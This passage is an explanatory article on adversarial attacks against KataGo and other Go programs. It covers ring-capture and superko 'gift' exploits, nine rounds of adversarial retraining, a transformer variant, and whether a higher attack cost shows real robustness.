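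The large-ring adversary is named for the oversized rings it induces KataGo to build. Kellin Pelrine copied its method and beat the December 2023 network on the third attempt, with the network using 4,096 visits. The other ring attack on that network was harder for a person to carry out, and took Pelrine more than 20 attempts even though the network used only 512 visits.

### The gift attack

The gift adversary is the only one in the study that found a new kind of weakness. As Tseng, Tan and colleagues (2024) explain in *Beyond the Board*, KataGo plays a stone that allows the adversary to capture two of its stones, as if it could then capture one back. But the recapture would recreate an earlier board position, which the superko rule forbids. KataGo has to play elsewhere, and the adversary uses its next turn to rescue a group that had been dead.

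In a comment on an online copy of *Beyond the Board*, Wu describes this as a blind spot only two or three moves deep. When he changed the superko rule in these positions, the network's predictions stayed the same. Similar shapes are common and harmless in ordinary games, so Wu's best guess is that the network never learned that the rule matters in this one case.

Search usually finds the danger because it is only a few moves away. The adversary's win rate falls sharply when KataGo uses more than 1,024 visits. Extra search helps less against a ring attack because the decisive mistake can come many moves before the capture.

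### Nine rounds of attack and retraining

The second defence alternates between training the agent and training the adversary. Tseng and colleagues started with the 2022 network and the original ring adversary. In each round, they trained the network until its results against the latest adversary stopped improving, then froze it and trained a new adversary to beat it. The network played 18% of its training games against the adversary and the rest against itself, to preserve its general skill.

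The last column of the table shows the most visits that each new adversary faced in training.

| Round | Cost of retraining the network | Cost of training the next adversary | Most visits faced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 238 | 1,024 |
| 2 | 16 | 439 | 1,024 |
| 3 | 10 | 273 | 256 |
| 4 | 8 | 1,195 | 256 |
| 5 | 12 | 862 | 32 |
| 6 | 38 | 304 | 16 |
| 7 | 20 | 491 | 64 |
| 8 | 32 | 308 | 16 |
| 9 | 85 | 1,005 | 512 |

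(The first adversary actually used 703 GPU-days because of a poor configuration. The 238 is an estimate of what it should have cost.)

Using 256 visits, each network soon beat the adversary it had trained against in more than 95% of games. It also kept beating the earlier adversaries, probably because its training data still included their games. But the ninth network lost 59% of its games to the ninth adversary at 4,096 visits, and 42% at 65,536. Training that adversary took 7,337 GPU-days over all the rounds, 26% as much compute as training the network.

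Tseng and colleagues also trained two adversaries against the ninth network without using any of the intermediate ones:

- The atari adversary started from an early version of the original adversary that had not yet discovered rings. It cost 1,401 GPU-days and won 81% of games against 512 visits, but only 4% against 4,096.
- The stall adversary started from the finished original and passes on its first few moves. It cost 2,434 GPU-days and won 91% against 512 visits, but only 5% against 4,096.

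Both searched slightly more than the network did at 512 visits. This does not explain their success, because they still won more than half their games with only 64 visits of their own.

The atari adversary leaves many of its own stones in atari, meaning that the opponent can capture them on the next move. It gets the network to build a ring containing bamboo joints, in which two pairs of stones face each other across a gap. This shape is normally reliable because if the opponent plays at one point in the gap, the player can connect at the other. The adversary threatens to cut a joint, the network connects it, and the adversary captures the whole ring. The network could have saved the ring by capturing one of the stones in atari instead.

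FAR AI describes the atari attack as qualitatively new, but it still works by capturing a ring, as do the stall adversary and all nine adversaries from the rounds. A human player who can defend against one of these attacks can probably defend against all of them.

The extra training also made the network slightly weaker at ordinary Go. The 2022 KataGo beat the ninth network in 66% of games when both used 4,096 visits, while the ninth adversary beat it in 59%. If each opponent played both colours equally often, the lower bounds on the network's exploitability are 0.32 from ordinary KataGo and 0.18 from the adversary. As with the two versions of AlphaZero, an ordinary opponent gave the higher bound. The adversary's result is still evidence of a specific weakness, because the adversary plays badly by normal standards.

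### A transformer in place of the convolutional network

The third defence tests whether the type of network causes the weakness. A convolutional layer passes information only between neighbouring points, which was part of Wu's explanation for why KataGo misjudges rings. A single transformer layer can pass information between distant points.

Tseng and colleagues trained a 16-layer transformer from scratch by self-play, using 563 GPU-days of compute. It learned more slowly than a convolutional network and needed 32,768 visits to play as well as the best humans. With 65,536 visits, it won two of three games against professionals.

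The original ring adversary won 2.5% of games against this program at 512 visits, despite never having played it before. An adversary that started from the original and trained for another 409 GPU-days won 78% of games against the program at 65,536 visits, again by capturing rings. Pelrine also beat the program with a ring attack.

The extra training for this attack used 73% as much compute as training the transformer. Including the original adversary's training, the total was more than four times the transformer's. The result shows that a transformer can have the same weakness, but it does not show that someone starting from scratch could find it with a fraction of the compute used to train the program.

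The distance information has to travel is probably not the main problem. On an 11-by-11 board, Tseng and colleagues built a ring position that Black was winning, but the transformer, with 512 visits, put White's chance of winning at 79.9%. When they moved one stone to break the ring, the estimate fell to 1.7%, which was about right. They do not rule out that a much deeper transformer might do better.

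They suspect that self-play is the cause, and Wu suggests how in comments on *Beyond the Board*. Fights involving rings vary in many ways, such as the size of the ring, the number of liberties, and whether the group inside can survive. Self-play covers ordinary fights well but produces few rings, and what the network learns from other fights does not carry over to rings well enough. The network therefore has many separate weaknesses, any one of which is enough for an adversary.

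### Why a defended agent needs a new responder

The original adversary had learned to beat an earlier network, so its failures against the defended programs show only that the old attack no longer works. LBR's losses to DeepStack are similarly limited evidence.

The retrained networks had learned to beat particular opponents, much as a poker solver can overfit to an abstract game. Testing against those same opponents cannot detect this overfitting. To judge an agent's worst case after changing it, researchers have to train a responder against the changed version.

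In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2025) describe a network that alternates between convolutional and transformer layers. What they call the attack probability was 23.91% for this network, compared with 70.44% for a purely convolutional one. The result is promising, but they measured it on 24 existing games by the original adversary, so the network still needs to be tested against an adversary trained to beat it.

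Even a newly trained adversary can make an agent look less exploitable than it is. The adversaries from rounds 5, 6 and 8 did poorly against the networks they had trained against when those networks used 16 or more visits. A researcher who stopped after round 8 might have concluded that the defence was working. But the ninth adversary beat all nine networks, even when they used 4,096 visits. The earlier adversaries had probably trained too briefly or converged on a poor version of the attack.

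The December 2023 network shows the same problem. The ring adversary trained against it won 27% of games at 65,536 visits, but the large-ring adversary, which had trained against a later network, won 35%. It therefore makes sense to test each network against all the old adversaries as well as train new ones.

### Whether a higher attack cost is progress

All the defended programs remained beatable, so the best argument for these defences is that they made attacks require more computing. Tseng and colleagues define an agent's resistance as the least computing needed to train an adversary that beats it at a given rate, where the adversary uses no more computing per move than the agent. No one can try every way of training an adversary, so each successful attack gives only an upper bound on the agent's resistance.

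KataGo shows signs of improvement. The 2022 network, searching with 10 million visits, still lost 72% of its games to the original adversary. The May 2024 network lost 56% to the large-ring adversary with 65,536 visits, less than a hundredth as much search. Neither the atari adversary nor the stall adversary learned to beat the ninth network at high visits. Tseng and colleagues report that attacks on the defended programs took more computing than the attack on the original KataGo.

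But the compute needed to train an adversary did not rise steadily. Two runs started from the May 2023 adversary. Training a ring adversary against the December 2023 network took 1,098 GPU-days. Training the large-ring adversary took only 293, and it did better even though it faced a network with more defensive training. The researchers think the first run was slow because of its long training schedule and an unlucky choice of attack. An estimate based on that run alone would have greatly overstated how hard KataGo was to attack.

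The extra work needed to find an attack also protects KataGo only until someone finds one. Later attackers can start from an existing adversary, and people can learn the method from its games. Making attacks harder to find is real progress against an opponent with few resources, but much less so against one who can reuse earlier work.

The defended programs also fail a simpler test, because they make losing mistakes that an ordinary human player would avoid. An amateur could defeat the ring attacks by capturing the small group inside the ring in time.

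FAR AI found that defending against any single, fixed attack was "quick and easy". Over the nine rounds, retraining the networks took 282 GPU-days, while training the adversaries took 5,114, about 18 times as much. Tseng and colleagues suggest that a program might become fully robust if it trained against enough different attacks.

But the defender has to find those attacks first, and about 95% of the computing in the nine rounds went into training adversaries. A way to find varied attacks with less computing would therefore help defenders too, as would a network that could learn the general idea of a ring from a few examples. The nine rounds showed no sign of such learning, since the ninth network still lost to new kinds of ring.

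### Current Go programs

KataGo has changed a lot since the May 2024 network. Its developers had already begun releasing larger networks that month, but Tseng and colleagues did not test them because their modified version of KataGo needed further engineering to run them. According to KataGo's training site, an even larger network became available in April 2026 and was the strongest as of July. AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, reported in its notice *Transformers are here* that KataGo released transformer-based networks around August 2026.

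No one appears to have published a test of any of these networks against a newly trained adversary. Two more years of training may have left them with fewer weaknesses, but the experiment with the 16-layer transformer gives little reason to expect the new design alone to remove those weaknesses. KataGo's official ratings do not measure this, because they come only from games between KataGo networks, which do not try to set up rings.

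Even less is known about other programs. The published win rates against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo come from an adversary that had trained only against KataGo, so an adversary trained against either program might do much better.
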